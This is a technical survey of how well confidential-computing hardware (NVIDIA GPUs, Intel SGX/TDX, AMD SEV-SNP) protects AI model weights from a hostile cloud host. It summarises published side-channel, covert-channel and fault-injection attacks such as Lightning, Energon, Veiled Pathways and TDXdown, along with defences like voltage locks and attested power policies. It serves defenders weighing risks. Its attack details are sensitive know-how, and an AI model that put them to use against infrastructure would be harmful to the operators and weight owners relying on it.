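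Bounce buffers slow transfers because they require copying the data twice. Blackwell GPUs can instead encrypt the link and read the virtual machine's memory directly, if the CPU and any switch between them support this.

GPUs have performance counters that help developers find slow code. Nertney and Mandakolathur acknowledge that an attacker could use these counters as a side channel to infer what the GPU is doing, so NVIDIA disables them in full confidential mode. They stay on in a separate developer mode, and according to ACM Queue, the attestation report shows when a GPU is in this mode. A key service that did not check that entry would release weights to a machine with working performance counters.

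### What stays unencrypted

A GPU's multipliers, like a CPU's, need the weights in plaintext. NVIDIA's documents are less clear about whether the GPU's memory is encrypted. The white paper mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which suggests that the weights are encrypted whenever the GPU isn't using them. But Gu and colleagues explain that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while it is working.

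NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* (2025) help resolve the conflict. They mention memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, whose memory chips sit outside the GPU package. They list no encryption for the high-bandwidth memory in the H100 and B200, which sits inside the package. Gu and colleagues are therefore probably right about the H100, and the B200 probably works the same way.

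| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell B200 | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Plaintext | Probably plaintext | Encrypted |
| NVLink between GPUs | Plaintext | Encrypted, according to the white paper | One GPU per virtual machine in the August 2025 release |

Plaintext inside the package is relatively hard to intercept. An attacker can't simply plug an interposer between the chip and its memory, and Gu and colleagues warn that opening the package is likely to destroy it. NVIDIA treats such sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. The RTX PRO 6000 needs encryption because its memory connections are easier to reach. The release notes don't specify whether that encryption is deterministic, so it is unclear whether attacks like HyperTheft could work on it.

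NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, is a bigger weakness on Hopper. A model too large for one GPU is split across several, which then exchange intermediate results. Hopper's mode for eight GPUs sends these results over NVLink unencrypted. If an attacker could record a layer's exact inputs and the matching outputs, each pair would give equations for the layer's weights, and with enough pairs the attacker could solve for the weights without measuring any power. Recording such a fast link would be difficult, and the inputs and outputs needed may not cross it, but the data would have none of the noise that hampers power analysis.

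Customers could not use Blackwell's encrypted NVLink at first. The white paper of August 2025 describes up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, but the release notes from the same month list a temporary limit of one. In a later benchmark, NVIDIA ran a model with 397 billion 8-bit weights in confidential mode on Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Those weights take up about 397 gigabytes, more than one such GPU can hold, so NVIDIA had presumably lifted the limit by then.

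### What the host can still observe

Gu and colleagues tested how well the H100 restricts access to its registers by trying to read every address in the 16-megabyte window that the GPU exposes to the host. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of about 4.2 million reads returned a value other than zero or an error code. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned such values. NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of these registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them contain power, temperature or clock speed readings. Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain them.

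The host can also watch the virtual machine and the GPU exchange management commands through shared memory. The GPU and driver encrypt the commands but leave the headers and queue positions readable, so the host can see when commands arrive and finish. It may also be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them by changing the queue positions. The duration of one type of transfer depended on its size, which could reveal how much data the virtual machine moved.

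These leaks could help an attacker align power measurements, one of the harder parts of power analysis, because they show when the GPU starts and finishes a piece of work. They don't directly expose weights, but the weights pass through a closed-source part of NVIDIA's software, and Gu and colleagues could only infer how it protects them. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

### Who can read or change the GPU's power settings

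On an ordinary server, NVIDIA's monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, can display a GPU's power draw, clock speeds, temperature and voltage, according to NVIDIA's manual. Administrators can also use it to change some settings. A weight owner assessing a confidential GPU needs to know whether the host can still read these measurements or change these settings.

The white paper, the release notes and the *Secure AI Operations Guide* by NVIDIA (2025) give only partial evidence on this. NVIDIA may specify it elsewhere.

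| Who | Reading power, clock and temperature | Changing power limits and clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential virtual machine | Can run nvidia-smi, but the documents don't list which readings work in confidential mode | Has the privileges to configure the GPU, but the documents don't mention power settings |
| Host | Should have no GPU driver, but can read 1,042 mostly unexplained register fields on the H100 | Not specified, though it can cut the GPU's power |
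| Board management controller | "Card health-only" information, with no list of the readings | Not specified |

The virtual machine seems to have more control over the GPU than the host does. The operations guide tells administrators not to install the GPU driver on the host, because the host would then take control of the GPU and could not pass it to the virtual machine. In the forum thread *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100*, a reply tells a user to check confidential mode with nvidia-smi inside the virtual machine, because the host is untrusted. If power settings were also managed from inside the virtual machine, a hostile host would lose its easiest way to change them.

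The board management controller is harder to assess. The white paper warns that an attacker's access to it could be catastrophic, so the GPU blocks every route to customer data and limits the remaining access to anonymous health information. A data centre needs some idea of a GPU's temperature to cool it, so this health information could easily include temperature, and perhaps power. The white paper discusses side channels involving the management controller and performance counters, but not power consumption.

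NVIDIA's benchmark on Blackwell Ultra lists a GPU power limit of 1,100, presumably in watts, so confidential GPUs run under one. Who set the limit doesn't affect the benchmark results, but it might affect the security of the owner's weights. If the host can lower the limit, it can throttle the GPU at will, as Liu and colleagues did with an Intel processor.

Closing every interface on the GPU wouldn't hide its total power use, because a graphics card draws current through its slot and power connectors, where someone with physical access can measure it. In its white paper, NVIDIA promises protection against "basic physical attacks" and gives interposers on the PCIe and memory buses as examples. Measuring current from outside the package takes less skill than opening it, but NVIDIA doesn't say whether it counts this as a basic attack.

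### Causing errors in a GPU

*Lightning* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) adapted the idea behind VoltJockey, the same group's earlier attack on processors, to GPUs. It assumed that the hypervisor couldn't read the customer's memory but still controlled the GPU's driver, including its power settings. On three consumer NVIDIA GPUs, including a GTX 1650, the driver could set the voltage very low and didn't cap the clock at a safe speed. Even within the permitted ranges, an attacker could combine a high clock speed with a voltage too low to support it.

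Random faults on the GTX 1650 lowered the accuracy of four small image networks by only 1.9% to 6.8%. *Lightning* therefore searches for the intermediate results where flipping one bit does the most damage, then tunes the timing, depth and length of the disturbance to hit them. This lowered accuracy by 64.5% on average and 78.3% at most. In a separate test on a network that recognises handwritten digits, 67.9% of attempts produced the wrong answer the attacker had chosen.

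To find these weak points, the attacker calculates how changes inside the trained network affect its output. This requires a copy of the victim's model or a good substitute, so the method is better suited to sabotaging a known model than to stealing an unknown one. Qiu and colleagues did not try to extract weights, but they suggested that the same faults might break encryption inside a TEE, as they had on CPUs.

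The experiments predate NVIDIA's confidential mode, which removes the driver from the host and blocks most registers, so an attacker would need another way to reach the voltage regulator or the clock. Qiu and colleagues note that some high-end cards connect the regulator through the kind of simple communication bus that *PMFault* exploited on server boards. It is unclear from NVIDIA's documents whether a host or management controller can reach that bus on an H100 in confidential mode.

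Even an attacker who could cause faults would struggle to get the encryption keys. Differential fault analysis requires a correct and a faulty encryption of the same input, but the counter changes with every message between the GPU and the virtual machine, so the input does not repeat. The receiver also rejects messages that fail an integrity check. The security processors inside the GPU, which check firmware signatures and sign attestation reports, are probably better targets. *Lightning* did not test them, and a fault there might let an attacker load unsigned firmware.

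Providers have a legitimate reason to want to control GPU voltage, since undervolting saves energy. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) models the resulting errors as mostly small changes to floating-point results, and argues that mild undervolting might even make image networks more robust to adversarial examples. A large undervolt makes the calculation unstable. For a weight owner, this means an operator could mildly undervolt a GPU for ordinary commercial reasons without customers noticing a difference in the answers.

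### Reading a GPU's power use

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing an attack on language models that uses GPU power readings. They used nvidia-smi without administrator privileges to record power and temperature about seven times a second while a GPU ran transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

When a small translation model ran on a laptop GPU, power rose to about 6 watts while the model processed the input, then climbed in steps to about 20 watts as it generated the translation. Each new word made the sequence longer and the calculation larger. Models with more layers drew more power and produced more steps. A convolutional network drew a steady 27.5 watts and showed no distinctive pattern.

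Chaudhuri and colleagues then tested an A40, a data centre GPU from the generation before Hopper. They recorded 100 two-minute traces for each model, trained a neural network on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. The network identified a language model's family with 95% accuracy and a vision model's with 91.25%. It classified the number of layers and attention heads (parts of a layer that relate words to each other) with 100% accuracy. They also report over 89% accuracy when other programs were running on the GPU.

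The attack recognises models from a list, or architectures similar to those in its training data, which might not include anything like a developer's unpublished design. The researchers started each recording with the GPU at 28°C and let it cool between runs, because a warmer GPU draws more power. They expect a real attacker wouldn't need to do this, since a busy server runs the same model continuously.

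These readings are far too coarse to reveal individual weights. If a GPU draws 300 watts while running a model with a billion weights, each weight accounts for about 0.3 microwatts on average, but the nvidia-smi display in *Energon* shows only whole watts. If the readings had one watt of random noise, detecting a difference of 0.3 microwatts would require averaging about 10 trillion of them, which would take about 50,000 years at seven readings a second. Detecting a weight's value would take even longer, because only part of its power use depends on that value.

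BarraCUDA and Kraken used physical probes and came much closer to recovering individual weights than software readings have. NVIDIA's encryption and register barrier don't block such probes. Software readings are dangerous because they reveal the model's architecture, which an attacker must know before carrying out either attack.

Chaudhuri and colleagues reported the leak to NVIDIA. The company replied that telemetry "should be disabled" for more sensitive uses such as confidential computing, and that it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. The reply doesn't make clear whether confidential mode disables the readings automatically or an administrator has to do it. If an administrator has to do it, a hostile host could leave the readings on.

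### Inferring power from the GPU's speed

Hot Pixels showed that computations on a GPU can change its clock speed. A hostile host can't run its own program on a confidential GPU to measure that speed, because the virtual machine has exclusive use of the GPU. But the host can time encrypted requests and responses, and on the H100 it can see when some management commands start and finish. Confidential mode therefore makes this attack harder but doesn't remove the timing signal.

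The signal from any one weight would be tiny. Suppose changing one weight among a billion changes the GPU's power use by one part in a billion. If power varies with the cube of the clock speed, a one-second calculation would take about a third of a nanosecond longer. In the attack on SIKE, the gap was 2.3 milliseconds, about seven million times as large, because one key bit could turn most of the calculation into zeros. An attacker would need to find an input that gave one weight similar influence over the rest of the model.

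The host may not need the clock to infer a model's architecture. How long a calculation takes depends on the number and size of the model's layers, and the host can observe this duration from the timing of encrypted traffic. NVIDIA would have to delay or pad the work to hide the duration, as Gu and colleagues suggest for transfers whose duration reveals their size.

### Customers who share a GPU

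NVIDIA offers two ways to share a GPU. Its Multi-Process Service (MPS) gives each program a portion of the processors and memory, but programs still share caches, memory bandwidth and other components. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) physically divides a data centre GPU into up to seven partitions, each with its own processors, caches and memory.

In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues found channels through both. Under MPS on an RTX 3080, a desktop GPU, the memory clock ran at 405 MHz when the GPU was idle and 9,251 MHz when any program was active. One program could keep the clock high for a chosen time while another read the clock speed through NVIDIA's ordinary monitoring interface.

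To send the letter "c", whose code is 1100011, the sender splits the code into 110 and 0011, or 6 and 3. It keeps the clock high for six units of time, lets it fall, and then raises it again for three. The receiver measures both high periods and recovers the letter. The channel carried 0.5 bits per second, so sending a 256-bit key would take about eight and a half minutes.

This channel did not work across MIG partitions. To communicate between partitions, Miao and colleagues used the PCIe connection to the CPU, which all partitions share. When one partition of an A100 copied data over this connection, copies in another took longer. A sender in one partition copied data to signal a 1 and did nothing to signal a 0, while a receiver in another timed its own copies. The channel carried 6.8 kilobits per second, with 3.3% of the bits wrong. At that rate, sending a cryptographic key would take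 a fraction of a second, but sending a trillion 16-bit weights would take about 75 years.

Both are covert channels, so the attacker first needs malicious code with access to the secret. Miao and colleagues also found side channels that don't require such code. On an A100, the hardware that decodes JPEG images was less busy when a model with more layers was training, because each batch of images kept the GPU occupied for longer. An observer with ordinary privileges could use this to tell four image networks apart. Miao and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA in February 2024.

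More recent work also tests GPU isolation. *Behind Bars*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper cited in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), describes an attack on the separation of caches between MIG partitions. *PAGE404* (2026) uses delays in moving data between CPU and GPU memory. In a test with 20 prompts on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, the attack detected when the model finished reading a prompt and when it finished answering, and used this to estimate the lengths of prompts and answers. This threatens users' privacy more than the weights.

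NVIDIA's secure modes avoid much of this problem by not letting customers share a GPU. The operations guide lists MPS and MIG as unsupported. The A100 and RTX 3080 used in *Veiled Pathways* belong to a generation without confidential mode, so the paper doesn't show that confidential mode fails. The restriction on sharing may not last, because dividing an expensive GPU among several customers saves money. In 2023, NVIDIA applied for a patent on confidential computing with partitioned processors.

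Exclusive use also doesn't prevent malicious code inside the virtual machine from signalling to the host. The code could vary the timing of its encrypted transfers to the GPU, and the host could read the pattern without decrypting anything. The weight owner has to prevent this by auditing the software that handles the weights.

### Other accelerators

Researchers have also designed TEEs for processors built specifically for neural networks, such as IPUs and NPUs. Gu and colleagues note that researchers usually have more freedom to change this hardware than to change NVIDIA's GPUs. One of these designs, TNPU (2022), adds integrity protection, which detects tampering with data. This doesn't hide power use, so such a design would still need to restrict access to its sensors and power controls.

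Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's private computing on TPUs are mainly meant to protect users' requests from the company that runs the service. If that company also owns the model, it only has to protect the weights from intruders and insiders. Its control over both the chips and the data centre could help, because it can decide which power readings leave the chip and who receives them. A developer who wanted to keep weights secret from that company would not benefit from this, and would need the same information about power controls that NVIDIA's customers need.

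### Whether a GPU leaks less than a CPU

The strongest reason to expect GPUs to leak less than CPUs is that a GPU performs thousands of multiplications at once, while the attacks on CPUs could isolate one instruction or repeat one encryption millions of times. Kraken required predicting the combined effect of sixteen results to see a single weight. PLATYPUS also used zero-stepping, which holds an enclave at one instruction, and Gu and colleagues describe no equivalent for calculations on a confidential GPU.

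Batching can also make these attacks harder. Servers often process many users' requests together, so each weight multiplies many inputs at the same time. Suppose a batch contains 64 requests that affect the power equally and independently, and the attacker sent only one of them. Even with a perfect probe, the correlation between the attacker's predictions and the measured power can't exceed one eighth, because the other 63 requests act as noise. The attacker would need about 64 times as many traces as with a correlation of one.

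But the host controls the network, so it can hold back other users' requests and fill the whole batch with its own. It then knows all 64 inputs multiplied by the same weight and can add up their predicted effects, much as Kraken did. To prevent this, the virtual machine could mix in dummy requests with secret inputs, but these would use computing time that could have served customers.

A typical language model reuses most of its weights for every word it generates, so an attacker can collect many measurements from one long answer. The weights stay the same throughout, as an RSA or AES key does, but the owner can't replace them as easily as a key.

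Because GPUs consume so much power, their draw can swing by tens of watts, which makes it easy to see when a model starts generating text or how many layers it has. These swings don't make an individual weight easier to see, because the other multiplications that cause them also add noise. The GPU's many sensors don't make it easier either, at least while they report only a few times a second. Faster power measurements would, and modern power management needs them to react to sudden changes in load. An attacker who can read those internal measurements has much better data than nvidia-smi provides.

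## Whether software power governors can be trusted in the cloud

A power governor is the software or firmware that chooses a processor's operating points and power limits. On a rented server the provider controls most of it, so a weight owner has to decide whether the secrecy of the weights may depend on the governor behaving well. The case against trusting it has four premises:

1. The governor's decisions affect protected code as well as everything else on the processor.
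2. The governor runs outside the trusted computing base.
3. Its decisions can make protected code compute wrongly or leak secrets.
4. Attestation covers only what it measures, which doesn't include these decisions.

If all four are true, the owner depends on software that a hostile provider can change, and has no way of noticing the change.

### Objections to the premises

The governor affects protected code. *Minefield*, by Kogler, Gruss and Schwarz, points out that privileged software controls DVFS, yet its effects reach every mode of the processor, including SGX. Slowing the clock can undermine security if a security mechanism depends on how fast the program runs, as one of TDX's did, which the TDXdown attack showed. Otherwise, a slow clock is arguably just another way to delay a program, which the host can already do because it decides when the program runs and how much of the machine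 it gets. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), a security analysis of Intel's confidential virtual machines, accepts that TDX can't guarantee availability for this reason.

*Intel TDX Demystified* lists the trusted computing base as Intel's processors, their built-in security features and some Intel-signed software: the TDX module (which stands between the hypervisor and the protected virtual machines), its loaders, and the attestation enclaves. Linux's governor isn't on the list. But recent processors choose most operating points in their own control logic, which is part of a chip the owner has to trust anyway. This takes away much of the host's freedom, but the host still sets the range and the power limit, and it may be able to turn hardware control off. In *TDXdown*, Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth (2024) turned it off before their attack so that an ordinary Linux driver could set the clock.

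I think the claim about errors and leaks holds because it is only about what can happen, but the evidence from actual attacks is a good reason not to exaggerate it. Intel's voltage lock ended the known attacks that used only software undervolting. The throttling attack on an SGX enclave took about 100 hours and needed the enclave to encrypt more than a petabyte on demand. Nobody has published an attack that recovers a large model's weights through a governor. A governor can even help protect secrets. *Maya* (2019) uses control theory to shape a computer's power use so that it masks what the computer is running, and tests the result against machine-learning attacks on two real machines. The danger from throttling also depends on how a key is used, and is small for a file key that the loader uses once at startup but greater for a signing key that the enclave will use on any request.

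The premise about attestation is the easiest for chip makers to change, and they have started to. SGX attestation shows whether software undervolting is off, and AMD lets a confidential virtual machine refuse to run unless the energy counters are off. But a governor may change the operating point many times a second, while an attestation report describes one moment, so attestation works best for settings that the hardware locks until the next restart. Attestation could also measure the governor's code, but that would help little, since a governor that works as intended can still leak information.

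The argument supports the narrower conclusion that the owner shouldn't let the secrecy of the weights depend on any governor decision that the hardware doesn't constrain, not that governors are dangerous in general.

### The answer for each adversary

If the attacker is another customer on the same server, an ordinary governor is trustworthy enough, because the provider wants to keep its customers apart and can withhold the energy counters and voltage controls from their virtual machines. The one gap is that the attacker can still push a shared processor to its power limit and time the throttling. Renting the whole server closes this gap, and a developer with a large model will often do that anyway.

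If the host is hostile or compromised, the attacker runs the governor. Reviewing the governor's code in advance doesn't help if the host can replace it afterwards. The owner can rely only on limits that the host can't undo, preferably ones the owner can check remotely.

The governor offers little protection against an insider with physical access. Chen and colleagues changed an SGX processor's voltage by sending their own messages to the regulator, which even a perfect governor would not have stopped. A technician can also measure current at the power connector without going through any software. The owner needs locked racks and trustworthy staff, or hardware that resists physical attack.

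### A stable operating point can still leak

Suppose a chip maker has solved the problem of faults. The processor accepts only operating points that its maker has tested, each with a generous voltage margin, and no software can get around this restriction. The host can still set the power limit, as it can on ordinary servers.

The processor has tested operating points at 2.0 and 2.1 GHz. With one secret, a protected program draws 19.4 W at 2.0 GHz and about 22.5 W at 2.1 GHz, since power rises roughly with the cube of frequency. A hostile host sets the power limit to 20 W. To average 20 W, the processor spends about 20% of its time at 2.1 GHz and the rest at 2.0 GHz, so its average frequency is 2.020 GHz. With another secret, the program draws 1% more power at each point. The processor can then spend only 13% of its time at 2.1 GHz, so its average frequency falls to 2.013 GHz. A job that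 took one second with the first secret takes about 3.2 milliseconds longer with the second.

Every operating point in this example is safe, and the program computes the right answer both times, so a filter that rejects unstable requests would reject nothing. Such a filter can prevent faults because the maker can test whether the processor works correctly at each operating point separately. It need not prevent leaks, because ruling those out requires comparing the sequences of operating points from runs with different secrets. Testing each permitted point, however carefully, doesn't show whether those sequences differ.

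This is essentially the attack that Liu and colleagues carried out at Intel, where lowering a limit let them recover every byte of an AES key. They explain that the processor computes a maximum frequency separately for each power and current limit and applies the lowest, so a malicious host needs to lower only one of several limits.

Le Gonidec and colleagues suggest letting only trusted programs change the power limit. An attacker would then have to raise the machine's workload instead, which is less practical but still possible. They also discuss changing the clock frequency at random, but warn that an attacker may still learn something because the processor has only a limited set of frequencies. The clock frequency still depends on the data under either measure.

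Decisions other than throttling may also leak information. Some recent x86 processors send the operating system hints about which core should run a program, and these hints can reveal power use even when the clock frequency doesn't.

### TDXdown: a slow clock that disabled a defence

Single-stepping makes many side-channel attacks far more precise, so Intel designed TDX to prevent it. When an interrupt stops a protected virtual machine, control goes to the TDX module before it goes to the host. The module treats the interrupt as normal if the program has advanced by more than twice the length of the longest x86 instruction, or if at least 4,096 ticks of the processor's timestamp counter have passed. Otherwise, it treats the interrupt as a possible attack and runs a random number of further instructions, up to 32, before notifying the host.

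The timestamp counter ticks at a constant rate whatever the core's clock speed. Wilke and colleagues realised that the host could therefore slow the core down to make the module overestimate how much work had been done.

Suppose the counter ticks at 2.8 GHz, and it takes 2,000 core cycles to enter the virtual machine, run one instruction and leave. If the core also runs at 2.8 GHz, this takes 2,000 ticks and the module raises the alarm. If the host slows the core to 0.8 GHz, the same 2,000 cycles take 7,000 ticks, so the module treats the interrupt as normal.

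On a fifth-generation Xeon with a base frequency of 2.8 GHz, Wilke and colleagues set the core to its minimum of 0.8 GHz and stepped through 1.26 million instructions. The program failed to advance in only 0.8% of steps, and a cache measurement let them detect these cases. The final instruction counts in their tests had no errors. They used the technique to exploit a leak in OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library, whose signing code reveals part of the temporary secret number in some ECDSA signatures.

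Their other attack, StumbleStepping, works even when the module detects the interrupts. The extra instructions that the module runs leave traces in the cache, and the host can count them from another core. Clock control helps here too, because the host slows the victim's core and runs its own at full speed, which gives it more cache measurements per instruction. They used StumbleStepping to attack wolfSSL, another cryptographic library.

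No fault occurred, and the core stayed within its normal range. The Xeon was running at 0.8 GHz, an ordinary power-saving state. A fault filter would have allowed the request, and freezing the energy counters would have made no difference. This is the best evidence I know of that designers have to treat the clock as an input from the attacker, even where nobody is measuring power.

After *TDXDown* (2024) described a way around the TDX module's check for single-stepping, Intel announced a fix in version 1.5.06 of the module. It rated the flaw's severity at 2.5 out of 10 and described the check as one of several layers of defence. Intel has a point that the attacked libraries had flaws of their own, which their maintainers needed to fix anyway. It considers StumbleStepping out of scope and leaves that problem to application developers.

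Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, in *TDXploit*, report that the fix stopped all known single-stepping attacks, but they present a new one that exploits a fundamental flaw in the defence. They report a single-stepping rate above 99.99%. SGX's counterpart, AEX-Notify, at least avoids the original mistake. *AEX-NStep* (2025), a paper on counting an enclave's instructions by other means, explains that slowing the clock doesn't work against AEX-Notify because the defence doesn't check whether the enclave has made enough progress.

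It is still unclear whether attackers can use zero-stepping for power analysis on TDX, as PLATYPUS did on SGX. Wilke and colleagues observed some zero-steps on TDX but left their use in attacks to future work.

### Remedies against unsafe operating points

Most proposed remedies target faults. They differ in how far they trust the host and in how much hardware they change.

If the operating system can't set the voltage, a hostile kernel can't set it too low. Le Gonidec and colleagues consider removing software control fully effective against faults caused through DVFS, but they warn that the kernel may have other, undocumented ways to change voltage or frequency. Removing software control doesn't slow programs down, but it limits the processor to the few operating points its maker defined, which may be far from what a particular chip could safely manage. Anything that goes through the power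 limit, such as throttling, still works.

For SGX, Intel locked the processor's own voltage interface in firmware and included the lock's status in attestation. This is better for a weight owner than an unattested lock because the key service can refuse machines without the lock. The lock doesn't cover the management controller's separate route to the voltage regulator, which PMFault used, and it wouldn't have stopped TDXdown, which changed only the frequency. Firmware could in principle lock the power limit in the same way, but providers would resist that because they use the limit to keep their servers within the available electricity supply.

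**Polling for unsafe settings.** Le Gonidec and colleagues describe a kernel module that repeatedly reads the voltage and frequency registers and checks that the values stay within a stable range. It slowed a standard set of benchmarks by only 0.28% on average and needs no new hardware. But a fault could occur between two checks, and how likely this is depends on how fast the hardware responds. In *SUIT*, Juffinger, Kalinin and colleagues (2024) measured an average of 335 microseconds for a voltage change on a server Xeon and 31 microseconds for the frequency change that followed. A module that checked every 100 microseconds would usually detect a request for a lower voltage before the request took full effect, but it could easily miss a brief change in frequency.

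The module also runs in the kernel, which a TEE is supposed to treat as untrusted. An attacker who controls the kernel can unload the module. Attestation can reveal that, but only when someone requests a new report, and a hostile kernel might keep the module loaded while rarely letting it run. The designers gave no method for updating the stable range as the chip ages. I think polling is reasonable protection against an intruder with limited access, but not against a dishonest provider.

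*Blacklist Core* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2018) proposes a small coprocessor for each core that intercepts every request for a new operating point. A machine-learning model trained on measurements of the device predicts whether the point is stable, and the coprocessor passes on only the requests predicted to be safe. If a fault happens anyway, the model becomes stricter, which lets it adapt to temperature and ageing.

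Because the filter is separate hardware, a hostile kernel can't unload it, and there is no gap between checks. Each coprocessor uses 10.5 milliwatts at 250 MHz. On a 64-core server processor that would be about 0.7 W, or 0.2% of a 300 W total. Deployment is the obstacle, because the chip maker has to add the coprocessors and the TEE's trusted software has to manage the filter's strictness. A model that learns from faults also can't prevent them until at least one has happened. Commands that reach the regulator from the management controller, or from a device soldered to the board, would bypass a filter on the processor.

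**Separate regulators.** The processor could have one set of regulators for protected programs and another for everything else. Le Gonidec and colleagues expect this to be expensive, and the trusted side would need its own power management software, which would enlarge the trusted computing base. Reserving certain cores for protected programs would be simpler, but they object that this abandons the main idea of a TEE, which is that protected and ordinary programs share the same hardware. They know of no published prototype.

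Their objection seems weaker in the cloud than on a phone, because a confidential virtual machine may well have whole cores, or a whole server, to itself. It is harder to decide who would control the second regulator. Nothing changes if the provider does, but if the customer does, the provider has to power and cool a machine whose power use it can't restrain. Separate regulators would also need separate power budgets, or one customer's work would still slow down another's.

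None of these remedies hides data-dependent throttling. Le Gonidec and colleagues found far fewer countermeasures against side channels than against faults, even though researchers have demonstrated more kinds of side-channel attack than of fault attack.

### The energy that a voltage lock gives up

Kogler and colleagues note that Intel's lock also blocked harmless undervolting used to save energy. *SUIT* gives the best available estimate of the energy savings lost, because Juffinger and colleagues designed it to save energy without making faults possible.

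SUIT relies on a few instructions failing at a higher voltage than the rest. The manufacturer would define two sets of operating points. The conservative set is the one that processors already have. The efficient set uses lower voltages and is safe only if the processor doesn't run the fault-prone instructions. When a program reaches one of those instructions, the processor stops and alerts the operating system, which switches to the conservative set for a while. The operating system chooses between the sets, but the processor allows the efficient one only when the fault-prone instructions are disabled, so a hostile kernel couldn't run them at a low voltage.

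Integer multiplication needs different treatment because some programs use it as often as once in 560 instructions. SUIT gives it four clock cycles instead of three, so it has more time to finish. In simulation, this slowed programs by 0.03% on average.

The gains depend on how far the voltage drops and how developers compile their programs:

| Voltage reduction | Efficiency gain, ordinary programs | Efficiency gain, programs compiled without vector instructions |
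|---|---|---|
| 70 mV | 5.1% | 10% |
| 97 mV | 11% | 20.8% |

The larger reduction uses up a fifth of the margin that manufacturers allow for ageing. Juffinger and colleagues argue that this is acceptable in data centres because they replace processors after a few years and keep them cool. Efficiency here means work done per unit of energy, so a gain of 11% cuts the energy for a job by about 10%, and a gain of 20.8% cuts it by about 17%.

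These figures come from a simulation of a Xeon, based on recorded instruction traces and measurements on real processors. SUIT needs new hardware, so no provider can get these savings today. The abstract describes a 3.79% performance "overhead" alongside the 20.8% gain, but the detailed results list a 3.8% performance increase. The increase must be right, because 3.8% more performance for 14% less power gives a gain of about 21%, while a 3.8% loss would give only 12%.

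AI servers would probably save less. Compiling heavy numerical code without vector instructions is a bad idea. It reduced the efficiency of one molecular simulation by 20.5%, while SUIT with vector instructions improved it by 12.4%. A model running on a CPU might also use fault-prone vector instructions so often that the processor rarely uses the efficient set. One benchmark used that set only 3.2% of the time and gained less than 0.5%. Where GPUs do the arithmetic, the CPU uses a small share of the server's power. If that share is a tenth, an 11% gain in CPU efficiency saves about 1% of the total.

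Juffinger and colleagues say that when a program runs in a TEE, the operating system can't emulate the instructions that SUIT disables, so it would have to switch operating points instead. These fault-prone instructions include AES, so each switch would presumably reveal to the host that the protected program had started encrypting something, which is useful for aligning power measurements.

I think the lock is worth using on a server that holds valuable weights. The stronger objection is that it applies to whole machines, so laptops and ordinary servers lose the savings even if they never run an enclave.

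### Power settings that a weight owner can check

AMD has gone further than Intel with the energy counters. The *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) documents the interface between the host and AMD's security firmware. According to a passage from AMD's firmware documentation quoted in a Linux developers' discussion, the host can disable RAPL while SEV-SNP is active, and a virtual machine's policy can require this, in which case the machine won't start unless the host has complied. The policy also appears in the attestation report, so the owner's key service can withhold the file's key from any virtual machine that lacks the requirement.

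In practice, Linux hosts could not meet the requirement. According to Andersen (2026), an AMD engineer, the kernel let a virtual machine request disabled counters but gave the host no way to disable them, so every virtual machine that made the request failed to launch. Andersen's proposed patch of February 2026 adds the missing setting.

Andersen describes the effect as freezing the counters on all cores until SEV-SNP shuts down. This protects better than adding noise, because the host learns nothing from a frozen counter, however many times it takes a reading. But the provider loses the energy readings for everything on the server, including its own software and any ordinary virtual machines.

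Intel TDX relies on the same energy filter as SGX, but Intel's guidance describes no equivalent of AMD's policy, with which a customer could require the counters to be off. An owner would have to infer from the platform's attested security version that the filter is present. When software turns on the filter, Intel advises reading the setting back, because the request may have no effect on some processors until the computer's maker supplies a new BIOS.

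Both mechanisms affect only the energy counters. The owner of a machine with frozen counters still doesn't know its power limit, or whether the host is about to lower the machine's clock speed to 0.8 GHz. The filter on TDX doesn't affect throttling either.

### Power control in an AI data centre

A cloud provider can't simply give up control of its servers' power. Suppose it has 1,000 servers that can each draw 10 kW and an electricity supply of 8 MW. This works as long as the servers average less than 8 kW. If they all become busy at once, the provider has to cap their power within seconds or risk tripping a breaker. If a customer demanded an unchangeable power limit, the provider would have to reserve the full 10 kW for each server.

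Intel says that operators sometimes use the processor's energy readings to manage power across a rack and to distribute work between servers. The filter makes the readings less useful for these tasks. Since 2024, it has added more noise on recent server processors as power consumption rises, so the readings are least precise near the processor's design limit, when operators most need them. Operators may well turn instead to readings from the board management controller, which are less protected because they bypass the filter.

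AI training creates a further problem because thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in step. Operators smooth these swings with batteries or capacitors in the rack, limits on how quickly a GPU may raise its power, or dummy work during the pauses. Stored energy can help secrecy a little by flattening the current that someone can measure at the building's supply, but sensors between the storage and the chip can still measure the swings. Limits on the GPU itself are more worrying because whoever controls them can slow the calculation.

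| Control | Who sets it | Can a weight owner verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software undervolting on SGX processors | BIOS and processor firmware | Yes, through attestation |
| Energy counters on SEV-SNP | Host | Yes, through the guest policy, if the host supports it |
| Energy filter on TDX | Processor, automatically | Indirectly |
| CPU clock range and power limit | Host | Not through any of the mechanisms described here |
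| GPU power cap | Unclear in confidential mode | NVIDIA's documents don't settle it |
| Board management controller | Data centre operator | SGX attestation doesn't cover its firmware |
| Rack-level capping and smoothing | Data centre operator | No, since TEE attestation doesn't extend to the rack |

The owner can verify the least about the controls at the bottom of the table, and these controls also affect the most machines at once. An intruder who took over a rack's power controller could throttle every server in the rack, which would mostly be useful for disrupting the service. Extracting a secret would still require precise timing and a program that used the secret repeatedly, and a controller that adjusts power for a whole rack is poorly suited to such an attack.

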